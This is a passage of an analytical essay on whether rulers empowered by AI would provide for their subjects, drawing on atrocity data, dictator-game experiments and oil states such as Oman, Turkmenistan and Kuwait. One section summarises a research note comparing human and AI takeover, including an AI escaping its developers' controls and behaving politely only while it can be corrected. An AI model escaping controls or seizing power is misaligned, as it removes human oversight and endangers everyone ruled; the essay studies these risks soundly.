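Althaus and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the mass killings under Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the Congo Free State mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers. By their count, 116 atrocities since 1800 have killed more than 100,000 people each, and the ten deadliest account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths.

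They counted an atrocity as fanatical if it involved totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism, and if this seemed to them to be among the handful of most important causes. They describe themselves as uncertain about many of the classifications and point out that they are not historians. Several choices affect the result:

- They included only deliberate killing. This left out the famines in British India, which killed around 25 to 30 million people, and the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million. Either would have been in the top ten.
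- They split the Second World War into three entries.
- They did not adjust for the size of the world's population. If they had, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have replaced a fanatical entry, making it seven out of ten.

None of these choices changes the broader finding that fanatics had a part in most of the deaths. The Second World War, Stalin, Mao and the Taiping Rebellion alone account for more than 100 million deaths.

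"Fanatical" is harder to define. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raised the massacres in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, when anti-communists killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism had largely driven those killings. That may be true, but a label that can cover communists, their killers and the democracy that encouraged the killers will fit a very large share of political violence.

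It is also hard to know what would have happened without the ideology. Another reader argued that Germany and Japan might have gone to war anyway, over territory and old grievances. This reader considered the Great Purge, in which Stalin's secret police tortured and shot hundreds of thousands of people for invented crimes, a much clearer case. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, found that all three were associated with atrocities between 1800 and 2020, religion more strongly than ethnicity. But Eswaran's model assumes that the killers want territory and hostility to another group adds to this motive.

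A ruler with AI might already have all the territory he wanted, but most of the atrocities by fanatics took place during wars, revolts or struggles for power, when the killers also had real enemies. The record is strong evidence that fanatics kill more people in such conditions, but weaker evidence that they would go on killing in complete safety. The best evidence that they would is probably the Great Purge and the murder of Jewish children.

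### Who would gain this kind of power

How much this matters depends on how often cruel people come to rule, and Althaus and Baumann argued in 2020 that they do so far too often. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had strong dark traits, and ruthless people who crave power have advantages in getting it. *What is malevolence?* adds that such people can be hard to recognise, partly because narcissists are often charming. They may also sincerely believe in a cause. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before it could benefit him.

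Callous people tend to be impulsive and bad at planning, which is mildly reassuring because many of them ruin their own chances of gaining power. But an AI system could do the planning for them.

Most fanatics who took power in the past did so by violence, as Lenin and Mao did. Hitler tried a coup in 1923, and after it failed he combined elections with terror. Anyone unwilling to have people shot would have struggled to win these contests for power.

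A takeover with AI might favour cruel people less. Althaus and colleagues suggest that AI could make coups possible through clever manipulation with very little bloodshed. People who would never order a massacre might then be willing to try, so there would be more plotters, but a smaller proportion of them would be cruel. Power might also go to somebody who already ran a government or an AI company and had reached that position through technical skill, inheritance or luck.

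*What is malevolence?* estimates that at least 2 percent of people are psychopaths. If each of them were 20 times as likely as anybody else to seize power, the chance that the ruler was a psychopath would be roughly 29 percent. If AI reduced that to twice as likely, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Most psychopaths are not sadists or fanatics, so the chance of a ruler who wanted to torment people would be lower still.

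But cruel people could still take power in a bloodless coup, and the same technology would make them harder to remove. Althaus and colleagues accept that fanatics and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but they worry about how much worse the result would be if such a person succeeded.

The risk would also return with each new ruler. If each ruler independently had a 4 percent chance of being a psychopath, the chance of at least one psychopath among ten successive rulers would be about a third. A single ruler who lived for centuries would avoid the risk that comes with each succession, but if he turned out to be cruel, his subjects could not expect his death to free them soon.

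## The view that a very rich ruler would provide for everyone

The fifth view is that most of the dangers described so far shrink as the ruler gets richer. A ruler who is neither a sadist nor a fanatic probably prefers, at least slightly, that people not starve. No government today could afford to keep everyone in the world from starving. If AI multiplied output many times over, doing so might cost a ruler so little that he would do it without much thought.

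### What it would cost

Suppose one ruler controlled the whole world and wanted to give each of its 8 billion people $20,000 a year. This would cost $160 trillion a year. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October forecast that world output this year will be just over $128 trillion. The plan would cost a quarter more than the world now produces. The table shows how quickly this comparison changes with growth, and how much depends on the ruler's share of output.

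| World output | Cost as a share of world output | Cost as a share of the ruler's income, if he gets a tenth of output |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2026 | 125% | 1,250% |
| 10 times larger | 12.5% | 125% |
| 100 times larger | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.125% | 1.25% |

These figures use market exchange rates, which don't account for lower prices in poor countries for things like rent and haircuts. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) also gives world output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for this and raises the total to about $223 trillion. By that measure, giving everybody what $20,000 buys in the United States would take 72 percent of present output. If a government collected that much in tax, many people would stop working, but this would not be a problem for a ruler whose machines did the work.

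At the 3.1 percent annual growth that the IMF expects for 2031, a hundredfold increase would take about 150 years. If full automation raised growth to 30 percent a year, it would take less than 18 years.

The calculation also depends on $20,000 still buying what it buys now. If demand from machines raised the price of land and energy until everything people needed cost ten times as much, the plan would again take 12.5 percent of an output a hundred times today's.

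### How little goodwill would be enough

An extra dollar usually matters less to people as they get richer. One simple way to express this is to assume that each doubling of an amount adds equally to the ruler's satisfaction:

satisfaction = ln(*c*) + *a* × ln(*g*)

Here *c* is what the ruler spends on himself and his projects, *g* is what he spends on everybody else, ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* is how much he cares about other people compared with himself. He does best by spending a share *a*/(1 + *a*) of his income on others, which is about 1 percent if *a* is 0.01. At today's world output, this would give each person about $160 a year, and many would starve. If output were a hundred times larger and he cared no more about others than before, each person would get about $16,000 a year.

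Foreign aid is a rough measure of goodwill towards powerless strangers. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about a third of 1 percent of their countries' income. If world output grew a hundredfold, the same share of it would come to about $5,300 per person, several times what the poorest people live on now. Donors gave about half of 1 percent in 1960, when they were much poorer, so the share has fallen as they have grown richer, though the total amounts have grown. They also give aid to win allies and contracts, so the part that comes from goodwill alone must be smaller.

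### Why a ruler might bother

Private luxury would take hardly any money away from this spending. A ruler who received all the output of an economy that had grown a hundredfold could buy a $500 million yacht every hour for about a thirtieth of 1 percent of his income. He would have to spend the rest on something else, and he might have several reasons to spend some of it on people.

Compassion is the most obvious reason a very rich ruler might provide for everyone, but people feel it most strongly for those near them. A ruler who would feed a hungry child on his doorstep may feel very little about the ten-millionth child on a list, and he can arrange never to meet either of them. In fundraising experiments, many people who gave to a collector at the door would have preferred to avoid the collector. AI might help, because a ruler would need to feel compassion only once, when he told his machines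 to feed everybody.

The ruler might also want admiration. Andrew Carnegie, who made his fortune in American steel, gave away about 90 percent of it and paid for more than 2,500 libraries. But in 1892 his company broke the union at its Homestead works and cut wages, and he believed that small sums given to ordinary people would mostly be wasted. A ruler who gives to be admired may likewise prefer building monuments to providing people with incomes. He might also be content with admiration from machines, although he could soon get bored of flattery he had programmed himself.

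A ruler's family and national ties can extend well beyond his cousins and old classmates, because he may think of everyone who speaks his language as his own people. He could give 50 million of them $20,000 each per year for $1 trillion a year. This would do nothing for the other 7.95 billion people, and foreigners would be in particular danger if one country's ruler got rich from AI while the foreigners' own economies collapsed.

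Public services might also continue out of habit. A ruler who took over a country with pensions and public hospitals would have to decide to end them, and he might never do so if machines ran them at little expense. People in countries that had never had such services would not benefit.

### Dictator games

The dictator game is the closest thing to an experiment on this view. An experimenter gives one player, the "dictator", some money and lets that player pass part of it to a stranger, who cannot refuse the split or do anything in return. A purely selfish dictator would pass on nothing. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled the results of many such experiments and found that dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money on average. About 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, so the others gave more than 40 percent on average.

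A ruler would need to give away far less than the several thousand laboratory players gave on average. But people would live under one ruler, who might be less generous than average, and more than a third of the players gave nothing. Some of those players might still have given up 1 percent of a fortune to keep somebody alive, since a stranger in the laboratory who receives nothing only goes home with less money.

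The standard game also leaves out every ruler's ability to take from subjects. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, added a taking option in an experiment with University of Maryland students. Both players started with $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave something | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | Gave $1.33 |
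| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 35% | Gave $0.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take up to $5 | 10% | Took $2.48 |
| The same, but both players had earned their money | 6% | Took $1.00 |

The chance to take a single dollar halved the proportion who gave anything. List's tentative explanation is that people follow the norms a situation suggests and want to avoid looking entirely selfish. If the worst they can do is give nothing, they give something, but if they could take the other player's money, taking nothing already seems decent. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, found a similar reversal and suggests that the generosity may be an artefact of the experiment. Engel reported that allowing dictators to take had no significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann rechecked the analysis and found that the option to take clearly reduced giving.

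In the last version, both players had spent half an hour sorting mail to earn their money, and 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took. A ruler who behaved like this would ignore people instead of providing for them. This restraint might weaken after automation, because people living on dividends or state payments would have money that looked less like earnings and more like the windfall in the third row. In that version, about half the dictators took at least $4.50 of the other player's $5.

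It is unclear how well students sharing small sums represent rulers. Players know that a researcher is studying them, and giving falls by about half when even the experimenter cannot tell who gave what. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a field test in which people received casino chips and could share them with a stranger. Of the 60 people who did not know they were in an experiment, none gave any. But this was one small test, and a stranger who gets no casino chips does not starve as a result. A ruler would know much more about how badly people needed his help.

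People give much more when they know something about the recipient. In one version of the game, dictators could identify the recipients, and recipients could tell them a little about themselves. The average gift rose to about half of the money. A ruler could give this kind of attention to a few hundred people at most, unless machines chose stories to move him.

People in dictator games seem to give away a slightly smaller share when they have more money to divide, but most of these games involve small sums. In an experiment with larger sums, two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 per person. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 in ways that benefited others, though only about $1,700 of that went to charity. The half whom researchers had asked to keep their spending private were about as generous as those who shared their decisions publicly. However, all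 of the recipients knew they were in a study, and none had seized power to get the money.

### Human rulers compared with AI rulers

The last difference is central to Forethought's research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). The note compares rule by a person or small group using AI with rule by AI itself, and tentatively concludes that rule by AI would be less bad.

The note gives two reasons to expect some decency from a human ruler. First, most people like happiness, love, games and friendship, so their wants are at least familiar, whereas an AI system might want something that seems worthless to any human. Second, callous people often treat others badly because they gain from it. A ruler who already had the whole world, advanced technology and material abundance would gain less from mistreating people, and might behave better once his power was secure.

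However, the kind of person who seizes power may be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and people sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge. Forethought thinks AI is less likely to have these motives, since developers will try not to train them into it. A human ruler might also make catastrophic mistakes in handling threats and commitments, though he could avoid many of them by taking advice from AI.

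The case for AI rulers relies on how today's systems behave. Developers reward them for being helpful, honest and harmless, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness in humans. Forethought accepts that this may be too optimistic, because future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward getting things done. An AI system that took over would also have escaped the controls its developers tried to build into it, which would show that training had failed to make it obedient. Forethought regards this as only moderate evidence that the system's other values were bad.

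Present systems are polite while people can still correct or replace them, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do with absolute power. The comparison also doesn't show whether either kind of ruler would be good. If abundance removes a ruler's reasons to mistreat people, he is more likely to leave them alone, but he would still need some goodwill, however slight, to feed them.

### Ambitions with no ceiling

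A ruler could have plans that use up any amount of money. If he wants to settle other solar systems, the thousandth spaceship may matter to him as much as the first. His satisfaction then looks more like this:

satisfaction = *c* + *b* × ln(*g*)

He now stops giving once another dollar spent on people is worth less to him than a dollar spent on ships, which happens when *g* equals *b*, whatever his income. If *b* is $1.3 trillion, each person gets about $160 a year from today's output, and still gets $160 when he is a hundred times richer. Much of the fifth view therefore depends on whether the ruler runs out of other things he wants to spend money on.

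Even this ruler might eventually need only a tiny share of his resources to support everyone. Giving 8 billion people ten kilowatts each, roughly what an American uses, would take 80 trillion watts. That is about four times what humanity uses now, but only about one five-trillionth of the Sun's output. Once his machines had spread across the solar system, he could leave the Earth to its inhabitants and hardly notice the loss. Before that, he would have to build his first factories and launch sites on the Earth, where every field and power station he left to people would slow him down.

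### Rank and rivalry

Some rulers might want other people to be poor so as to stand above them, though generosity would barely narrow the gap. A ruler with 100 times today's world output who gave everyone $20,000 would still have more than 600 billion times the income of an ordinary person. He would refuse only if he wanted to see people beg, or if he wanted human servants and knew that nobody with $20,000 a year would take the job. The second motive seems quite plausible in a ruler who found machines dull company. He would then still depend on other people in a small way, which would give him a reason to keep at least some of them poor.

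Rival states are a more serious obstacle, because they could punish a ruler for being generous. In the last step of the intelligence curse, a government that taxes its AI companies to support everybody falls behind its competitors. How far behind depends on when the support begins. Suppose that two states reinvest their output and grow by 30 percent a year, and one of them begins paying its people a fixed income that takes 1.25 percent of its output. Because the payment is fixed, its share of output shrinks every year. The generous state ends up about 1.25 percent smaller than its rival, or about two and a half weeks behind. If it begins when the payment takes 12.5 percent of output, it ends up about six months behind.

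A six-month lead might decide an arms race, so a well-meaning ruler could be tempted to put off providing for people until he was richer. People who had already lost their wages might not live that long. Two rulers who both wanted to help could agree to start paying at the same time, and each could easily check that the other had started, since payments to millions of people are hard to fake.

### When goodwill ends

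Generosity can stop even when it costs the giver little. Foreign aid made up about 1 percent of US federal spending when the government closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025. If a ruler's goodwill had a 1 percent chance of lapsing each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. The ruler's successor might also feel no goodwill toward the subjects.

A ruler could try to make his generosity permanent by ordering his machines to continue the payments after his death. Technology that would let a fanatic's campaign outlive him would work equally well for this. Without such machines, gifts meant to last for ever have depended on later rulers. Wealthy people in medieval England left land to pay priests to pray for their souls, and some of these foundations also ran schools or gave money to the poor. In 1547 the government of Edward VI abolished the foundations and took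 their property.

People who lived on a ruler's payments would also have to stay in his favour. Around 1930 the Soviet authorities denied ration cards to former traders, priests and others whom they had stripped of the vote, and often to their families. A ruler who fed everybody could likewise cut off anyone who annoyed him, and he would save $20,000 a year for each. Even if he had no security reason to do so, he might do it because he was vain or easily offended.

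He could give people more independence by handing each of them land or shares worth, say, $400,000, which would yield $20,000 a year at a 5 percent return. For 8 billion people, this one-time gift would cost a quarter of one year's output in the hundredfold economy. But the gift would be safe only if he also gave up the power to take it back, and a ruler with only mild goodwill might be much less willing to give up that power than the money.

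## How oil-rich rulers have treated people they did not need

Rulers with oil have needed their subjects' work less than most rulers have, and some have treated their people far better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per inhabitant a year from oil and gas between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and the rulers who took power in that decade were still in power in 2010. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

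Part of the gap reflects Equatorial Guinea's later start. Oman has exported oil since 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea produced hardly any before the 1990s. But by 2010 its government had received large oil revenues for more than a decade, and young children there were still dying at a higher rate than in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole.

### How Oman's government became generous

Oman's government was slow to share its oil wealth with its people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, reconstruct this history from British diplomatic records. When the oil money began to arrive, Sultan Said bin Taimur ruled a largely illiterate country with almost no roads or hospitals. He was obsessed with staying out of debt and usually stalled the few school and health projects he had started. His 1968 budget devoted 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

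A rebellion began in 1965 in Dhofar, in southern Oman. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and announced they would liberate the whole country and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Their main complaint was that Omanis were still poor although the country had oil and its neighbours were prospering. Said thought schools would only make the rebellion worse. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. He was following the logic Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe, in which a frightened ruler withholds whatever might help people organise.

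By mid-1970 the rebels were winning in Dhofar, and another group had started to organise young people elsewhere in Oman. After this group attacked the army, Said's son Qaboos and the British deposed him in July. Both believed Oman had to develop quickly to prevent a revolution. Within days Qaboos ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies. Government spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose by another 70 percent in 1972. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29.

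Qaboos also spent more on the army, and he could afford both because oil income was growing so fast. In 1975 defence and security still took 45 percent of a much larger budget. According to British reports, the new services were winning Dhofaris back to the government before the end of 1970. By 1976 Qaboos had defeated the rebels, with help from Iranian troops.

The diplomats who wrote these reports had helped put Qaboos in power, so they may have flattered him. Eibl and Hertog think this unlikely, because the reports were confidential and the same diplomats had complained freely about his father. Said's case is a bigger difficulty, because he faced the same rebels as Qaboos and refused to change. The rebel threat made Oman's government generous only because somebody could remove a ruler who ignored it. If nobody had been able to depose Said, he might have gone on refusing to build schools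 until he died.

Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea took power by overthrowing his uncle in 1979, and in 2004 foreign mercenaries plotted to fly in and replace him with an exiled politician. Building clinics would not have protected him against relatives or mercenaries. Moroccan soldiers guarded him for years, so he relied less than most dictators on the loyalty of his own people. He and a small circle have kept most of the oil wealth, and the state does little apart from providing security.

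### Why a threatened ruler might pay for schools

Eibl and Hertog expect an oil-rich ruler to keep most of the money unless something forces him to share it. Schools and clinics would bring him little extra revenue, and educated people might cause him trouble. An organised mass movement gives him a reason to share the money, because he could lose everything.

Suppose a programme of schools and clinics costs 25 a year and reduces the ruler's chance of losing that year's income by 5 percentage points. If his income is 1,000, the programme saves him 50 on average, so it is worth the money. If his income is 100, it saves him only 5, and he would do better to take the risk or spend a smaller sum on police instead. The programme would save nothing for a ruler whom nobody could overthrow, however rich he was.

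How rulers treat their subjects also depends on the kind of threat they face. People who want to take over the central government often have supporters who would settle for a better life under the existing one. Separatists want their own state, so better national services are less likely to satisfy them, and governments usually treat them as a military problem. A ruler can buy off plotters within the elite one at a time, without building anything for the public.

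A ruler could also rely on force alone, but his soldiers might desert or the conflict might spread. Qaboos had good reason to worry about this in 1970. A ruler with an obedient robot army would have much less reason to worry, and so less reason to buy people off.

### The statistical evidence

To find out whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog used V-Dem, a database in which experts rate countries' politics. It rates, on a scale from 0 to 4, how active movements that want to fundamentally change the political system are. They counted a country as threatened from the first year it scored at least 3, which means that a movement posed a substantial threat to the regime. They distinguished separatist movements from left-wing, right-wing and religious ones, which they classed as seeking central power. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person a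 year in oil rents.

Their main method, generalised synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in each threatened country without the threat. It first identifies trends shared by countries without such a threat, such as a worldwide rise in school attendance. It then measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat, and uses that to project its later path. The estimated effect is the actual outcome minus this projection. If the projection puts secondary enrolment at 40 percent and the real figure is 55 percent, the effect is 15 percentage points.

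The table shows average effects over the 15 years after a threat began. The two equality measures run from 0, where at least 75% of people lack decent basic services, to 4, where fewer than 5% lack them.

| | Oil-rich, movement seeking central power | Oil-poor, movement seeking central power | Oil-rich, separatists | Oil-poor, separatists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of health care | +0.25 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
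| Equality of education | +0.22 | no clear change | +0.36 | −0.12 |
| Primary enrolment (percentage points) | +9.7 | −5.9 | −8.9 | +11.5 |
| Secondary enrolment (percentage points) | +15.0 | no clear change | no clear change | −5.5 |

Only oil-rich countries facing a movement that sought central power improved on all four measures. The 15-point gain in secondary enrolment is large but comes from just nine countries. The results for primary enrolment are erratic, partly because they come from even fewer countries and partly because enrolment in many countries was already close to 100 percent.

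Eibl and Hertog checked these results with a difference-in-difference design, which compares how much threatened countries changed with how much other countries changed over the same years. This let them estimate how the effect varies with oil income. For movements seeking central power, their estimate for secondary enrolment works out as

effect in percentage points = −3.0 + 1.22 × ln(yearly oil rents per person in dollars)

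At $8,000 per person, the effect is about 8 points, roughly half the estimate from the main method. At $100, it is less than 3 points. The same calculation for separatist movements gives about 9 points at $8,000, so the kind of threat seems to make little difference on this measure. The evidence for a difference is stronger for equality of health care and education.

The main findings survived several other checks, including leaving out the Middle East and North Africa. They also held for governments that did not depend on foreign support, which matters because of Britain's role in Oman. But only left-wing movements clearly had this effect. Perhaps only they demanded that the government share its wealth, though there were too few of the others to be sure. The pattern also did not appear when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil income with foreign aid or income from minerals. Those incomes are usually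 much smaller, but we should still be cautious about applying the result to income from AI.

Bad schools may cause rebellions, and unusually bad schools might have improved anyway. Eibl and Hertog reply that before the threats arose, the threatened countries had been following the same trends as their comparison groups. They add that if bad services were getting worse, any improvement would first have had to overcome that decline.

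### Would generosity outlast the threat?

If threats make oil-rich rulers generous, removing those threats could remove their reason to provide. Eibl and Hertog also found that repression rose after every kind of threat, in oil-rich and oil-poor countries alike. Rulers like Qaboos fought their opponents while paying for everyone else's schools. Feeling threatened therefore seems to make rulers cruel, but it also makes some of them provide. A ruler with nothing to fear might repress people less but also provide less for them, which would leave them neglected.

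This is an inference, because no oil-rich ruler has ever been completely safe. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil-rich rulers who faced no such movement provided less than governments without oil. Their comparison shows that threatened rulers improved services more than they otherwise would have, but not how much a safe ruler would provide.

Services can also continue after the danger has passed. Oman's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet its government has kept providing generous services, possibly because cutting them would give people a reason to rebel. When Omanis protested about jobs and corruption in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs. Oman's rulers have therefore never been free of threat, but habit or a sincere wish to help could also explain why the services continued.

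Botswana shows that a government can share its wealth even when no rebellion threatens it. The country began large-scale diamond mining in 1971, had no significant revolutionary movement, and raised school attendance much faster than similar countries. Its leaders did have to win elections, though one party won all of them until 2024.

A different kind of insecurity, the expectation of losing power soon, seems to make rulers treat their subjects worse. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021), which compares nondemocratic governments around the world, finds that oil harms children's survival most under autocrats who expect a short time in power. This fits Olson's theory that a ruler who may soon be gone takes what he can.

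### Does oil make people better off on average?

Researchers disagree about whether oil has made people in oil states healthier. Wigley (2017), in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, studied 167 countries and found that oil-rich ones had reduced deaths among children under five by less than the others had. Wigley argues that a government with oil revenue has less incentive to improve children's health. Cotet and Tsui (2010), in *Resource Curse or Malthusian Trap?*, found instead that oil-rich countries had gained more in health than others. In a 2013 article, they again found that oil production was associated with lower infant mortality and longer lives.

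Researchers disagree partly because they treat national income differently. Most studies that find harm control for gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which means they compare oil states with other countries of the same income. This can be misleading because oil itself raises GDP. In a poor country without oil, for example, 100 of every thousand children might die young. Oil might raise the country's average income from $2,000 to $10,000 and reduce the deaths to 70. If only 30 die in a typical country that earns $10,000 per person from factories and farms, controlling for GDP would make oil appear to have caused 40 deaths per thousand, when it had prevented 30.

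The 30 lives saved show that the oil did people some good, while the gap of 40 shows how much more the same income does when people earn it themselves, presumably because they can spend it on their own children and the government depends on them for taxes. If AI worked like oil, people could be better off than they are now and still get only a small part of what the country could afford.

One way around the problem is to follow countries before and after they became rich in oil. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, did this for 17 countries that had almost no resource wealth in 1950 and later became resource-rich, nearly always from oil or gas. Their GDP per person rose by about 36 percent relative to countries that stayed resource-poor. In the poorer of the 17, people gained about 0.9 extra years of schooling on average, and infant deaths fell by an extra 11 per thousand births.

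The result for infant deaths is the weaker of the two, because these deaths were already falling faster before oil production began. When Smith compared each country with a synthetic version of itself, infant mortality improved in six, got worse in three and barely changed in two. Smith considers Equatorial Guinea more a failed opportunity than a country harmed by oil, since its infant mortality was already among the worst in the world before the discovery.

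People in these countries gained schooling but not political power. Eight of the new resource states in Africa and the Middle East were not democracies in 1970, and none of the eight was a democracy in 2008. By then, half of the 32 comparable countries without such wealth had become democracies. Smith found that, in the ten countries with usable figures, the rest of the economy was about 17 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Much of what people had gained therefore depended on the government continuing to share the oil money.

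A study's results may also depend on how long after an oil discovery it measures them. Grecu and Bataille (2022), in *Oil discoveries and gender inequality*, found that infant mortality rose in the years after a country discovered a giant oil field, but that the effect faded and eventually reversed. They suggest that men went to work in the oil industry while women took on heavier work at home, and that government health spending came later. If AI put people out of work years before it made the government rich, the money to repair the harm could also come late.

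### Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan has the world's fourth-largest reserves of natural gas. Its first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, spent much of the income on marble buildings and monuments, including a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. In 2004 he dismissed about 15,000 health workers and replaced them with conscripts. The next year he ordered hospitals outside the capital, Ashgabat, to close, saying that sick people could travel there. In early 2006 he stopped the pensions of around 100,000 old people and reduced those of many others. He had also shortened schooling to nine years.

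Niyazov faced no mass movement that could threaten him over these things. He had far more reason to fear his own officials, some of whom he accused of trying to kill him in 2002. Many of the people he then had arrested disappeared into prison. This combination of repression and neglect is what one would expect if rulers respond to any threat with repression but provide welfare only when the threat comes from the masses.

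He did give everyone free gas, electricity, water and salt. Gas was so plentiful that this cost him little, which somewhat supports the view that rulers share what they will hardly miss. But he could also have kept hospitals open for the country's roughly five million people for a small part of what he spent on construction.

After Niyazov died in December 2006, his successor, Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov, restored the pensions and lengthened schooling again. He needed pensioners no more than Niyazov had, so the difference was probably in his character or his wish to seem better than his predecessor. But Watters, who runs the campaign group Crude Accountability, writes that the president personally controlled most of the gas money while health care and education received less and less. In 2019 the government stopped providing free gas, water and electricity.

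A state can evidently neglect most of its people while being very cruel to a few. Both men neglected prisons less than hospitals. In 2013 Turkmenistan held more than 30,000 prisoners, or 583 per 100,000 people, and campaigners have documented 121 people who vanished after their arrest.

### Citizens, migrants and stateless people in Kuwait

Kuwait is a better test of whether a rich ruler provides for everyone, because the same government treats three groups of people very differently.

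| Group | Approximate number | What the state needs from them | How it treats them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 1.5 million | Loyalty more than work | Provides state jobs, housing loans, free schools and free health care |
| Migrant workers and their families | Nearly 3 million | Most of the country's labour | Lets them earn wages but can deport them |
| Bidoon (stateless people) | 100,000 | Little since it dismissed most of them from the army | Classes them as illegal residents and restricts their access to services |

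One explanation for such differences is that rulers who want to stay in power share oil money in proportion to the danger each group poses (Cammett, Diwan and Leber 2019, *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*). Kuwaiti citizens have repeatedly been able to cause trouble. In 1958 a nationalist rally drew a reported 20,000 students in a country of barely 200,000 people, and the government greatly expanded welfare around that time.

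Cammett and colleagues give two other reasons why the Gulf monarchies share more with their citizens than countries such as Iraq and Algeria do. The monarchies have much more oil income per citizen, and some of their rulers had struck bargains with leading families and tribes before the oil arrived. These explanations are hard to separate because Kuwait had all three advantages.

The migrants show that being needed brings wages but not necessarily rights. Under the sponsorship system, a migrant's right to live in Kuwait depends on an employer. Since July 2025, foreigners who work for private companies have also needed their employer's permission to leave the country. In June 2024 a fire in a crowded workers' building in Mangaf killed about 50 people, most of them Indian. Kuwait needs migrants as a group, but it can replace any one of them, much as Leopold's agents could replace a villager.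 If robots could do the building and cleaning, the government could stop renewing residence permits, and most migrants would have to go home. Robots might have taken the jobs there as well.

Many of the Bidoon descend from nomads whose families did not register when Kuwait drew up its list of citizens around 1960. For years they could use state schools and hospitals, and they supplied a large share of the ordinary soldiers and policemen. In 1986 the government began to treat them as illegal residents. After the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91, it dismissed most of them from the army and police and accused some of having collaborated. By then American forces were protecting the country, so Kuwait could manage without the Bidoon. Suspicion and the low oil price of the 1980s probably mattered too, and it is difficult to say how much of the change happened because Kuwait no longer needed them.

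A Bidoon family depends on an identity card that the authorities can refuse to renew. Without a valid card, it is hard to get a legal job, use a bank account or register a birth. When Bidoon protested in 2011, the police broke up the demonstrations with tear gas, and the government promised free schooling and health care, which it has only partly provided.

Kuwait's treatment of the Bidoon is strong evidence against the view that a very rich ruler would provide for everyone. Giving all of them citizenship would increase the number of citizens by less than 7 percent, and Kuwait has been rich enough to do this for more than half a century. Its rulers have been generous to the people they count as their own. People living under rulers made rich by AI would want to know whether those rulers counted them as their own, as well as how rich the rulers were.

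A ruler can also change his mind about who counts as a citizen. Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament in May 2024, and since then the government has withdrawn citizenship on a larger scale than ever before. Many of those affected are women who became Kuwaiti by marriage. Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, describes a campaign against thousands of men, women and children that violated human rights law. The National reported one round in June (*Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026) and another in October that included a billionaire (*Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). Arab Times reported a further decision in early December (*Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026).

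The government presents the campaign as a review of citizenship files. Saving money seems unlikely to be the main motive, because removing 2,000 people from 1.5 million raises everyone else's share by only about 0.13 percent, and the government has said that many of the wives will keep their state benefits. But the campaign shows how insecure state support can be when it depends on a legal status that the ruler can take away. It sped up after the ruler closed the parliament, which might have objected.

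### Norway

Norway already had a stable democracy and a welfare state when an American company found the huge Ekofisk field under the North Sea in 1969. The country's national insurance scheme, which covers pensions, sickness and unemployment, had started in 1967. Voters and taxpayers had built the welfare state without oil, so the oil money went to a government that already had to provide for people.

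In Smith's study, the five rich democracies that found oil or gas, including Norway, Britain and Denmark, kept the highest possible democracy score throughout. Their incomes grew no faster than those of similar countries without oil, and the effect on schooling was small and unclear.

Norway also chose to keep relying on its taxpayers. The government puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and its guideline is to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, which cover most of the budget, so the country never became a rentier state in the full sense.

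A country could try to follow Norway's example by writing people's claims on the income into law before AI made most work unnecessary, while people could still vote, strike and refuse to pay taxes. Kuwait's citizens also had a constitution and an elected parliament, but their emir could suspend both.

### What oil states cannot show

Oil-rich rulers still needed human soldiers. Said's army had British officers and many recruits from Baluchistan, across the Gulf of Oman. They might not share the population's grievances, but they could still desert or help someone else take power. The British officers did not defend Said when his son Qaboos moved against him.

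These rulers also needed foreign buyers. Turkmenistan sent nearly all its gas through Russia until a pipeline to China opened in 2009, so Russia could have cut off much of Niyazov's income. Buyers have seldom used such power to help a ruler's subjects, and American companies kept pumping Obiang's oil regardless of how he spent the money. A ruler whose machines made everything he wanted would not need to sell anything abroad, so foreign buyers would lose even this weak influence over him.

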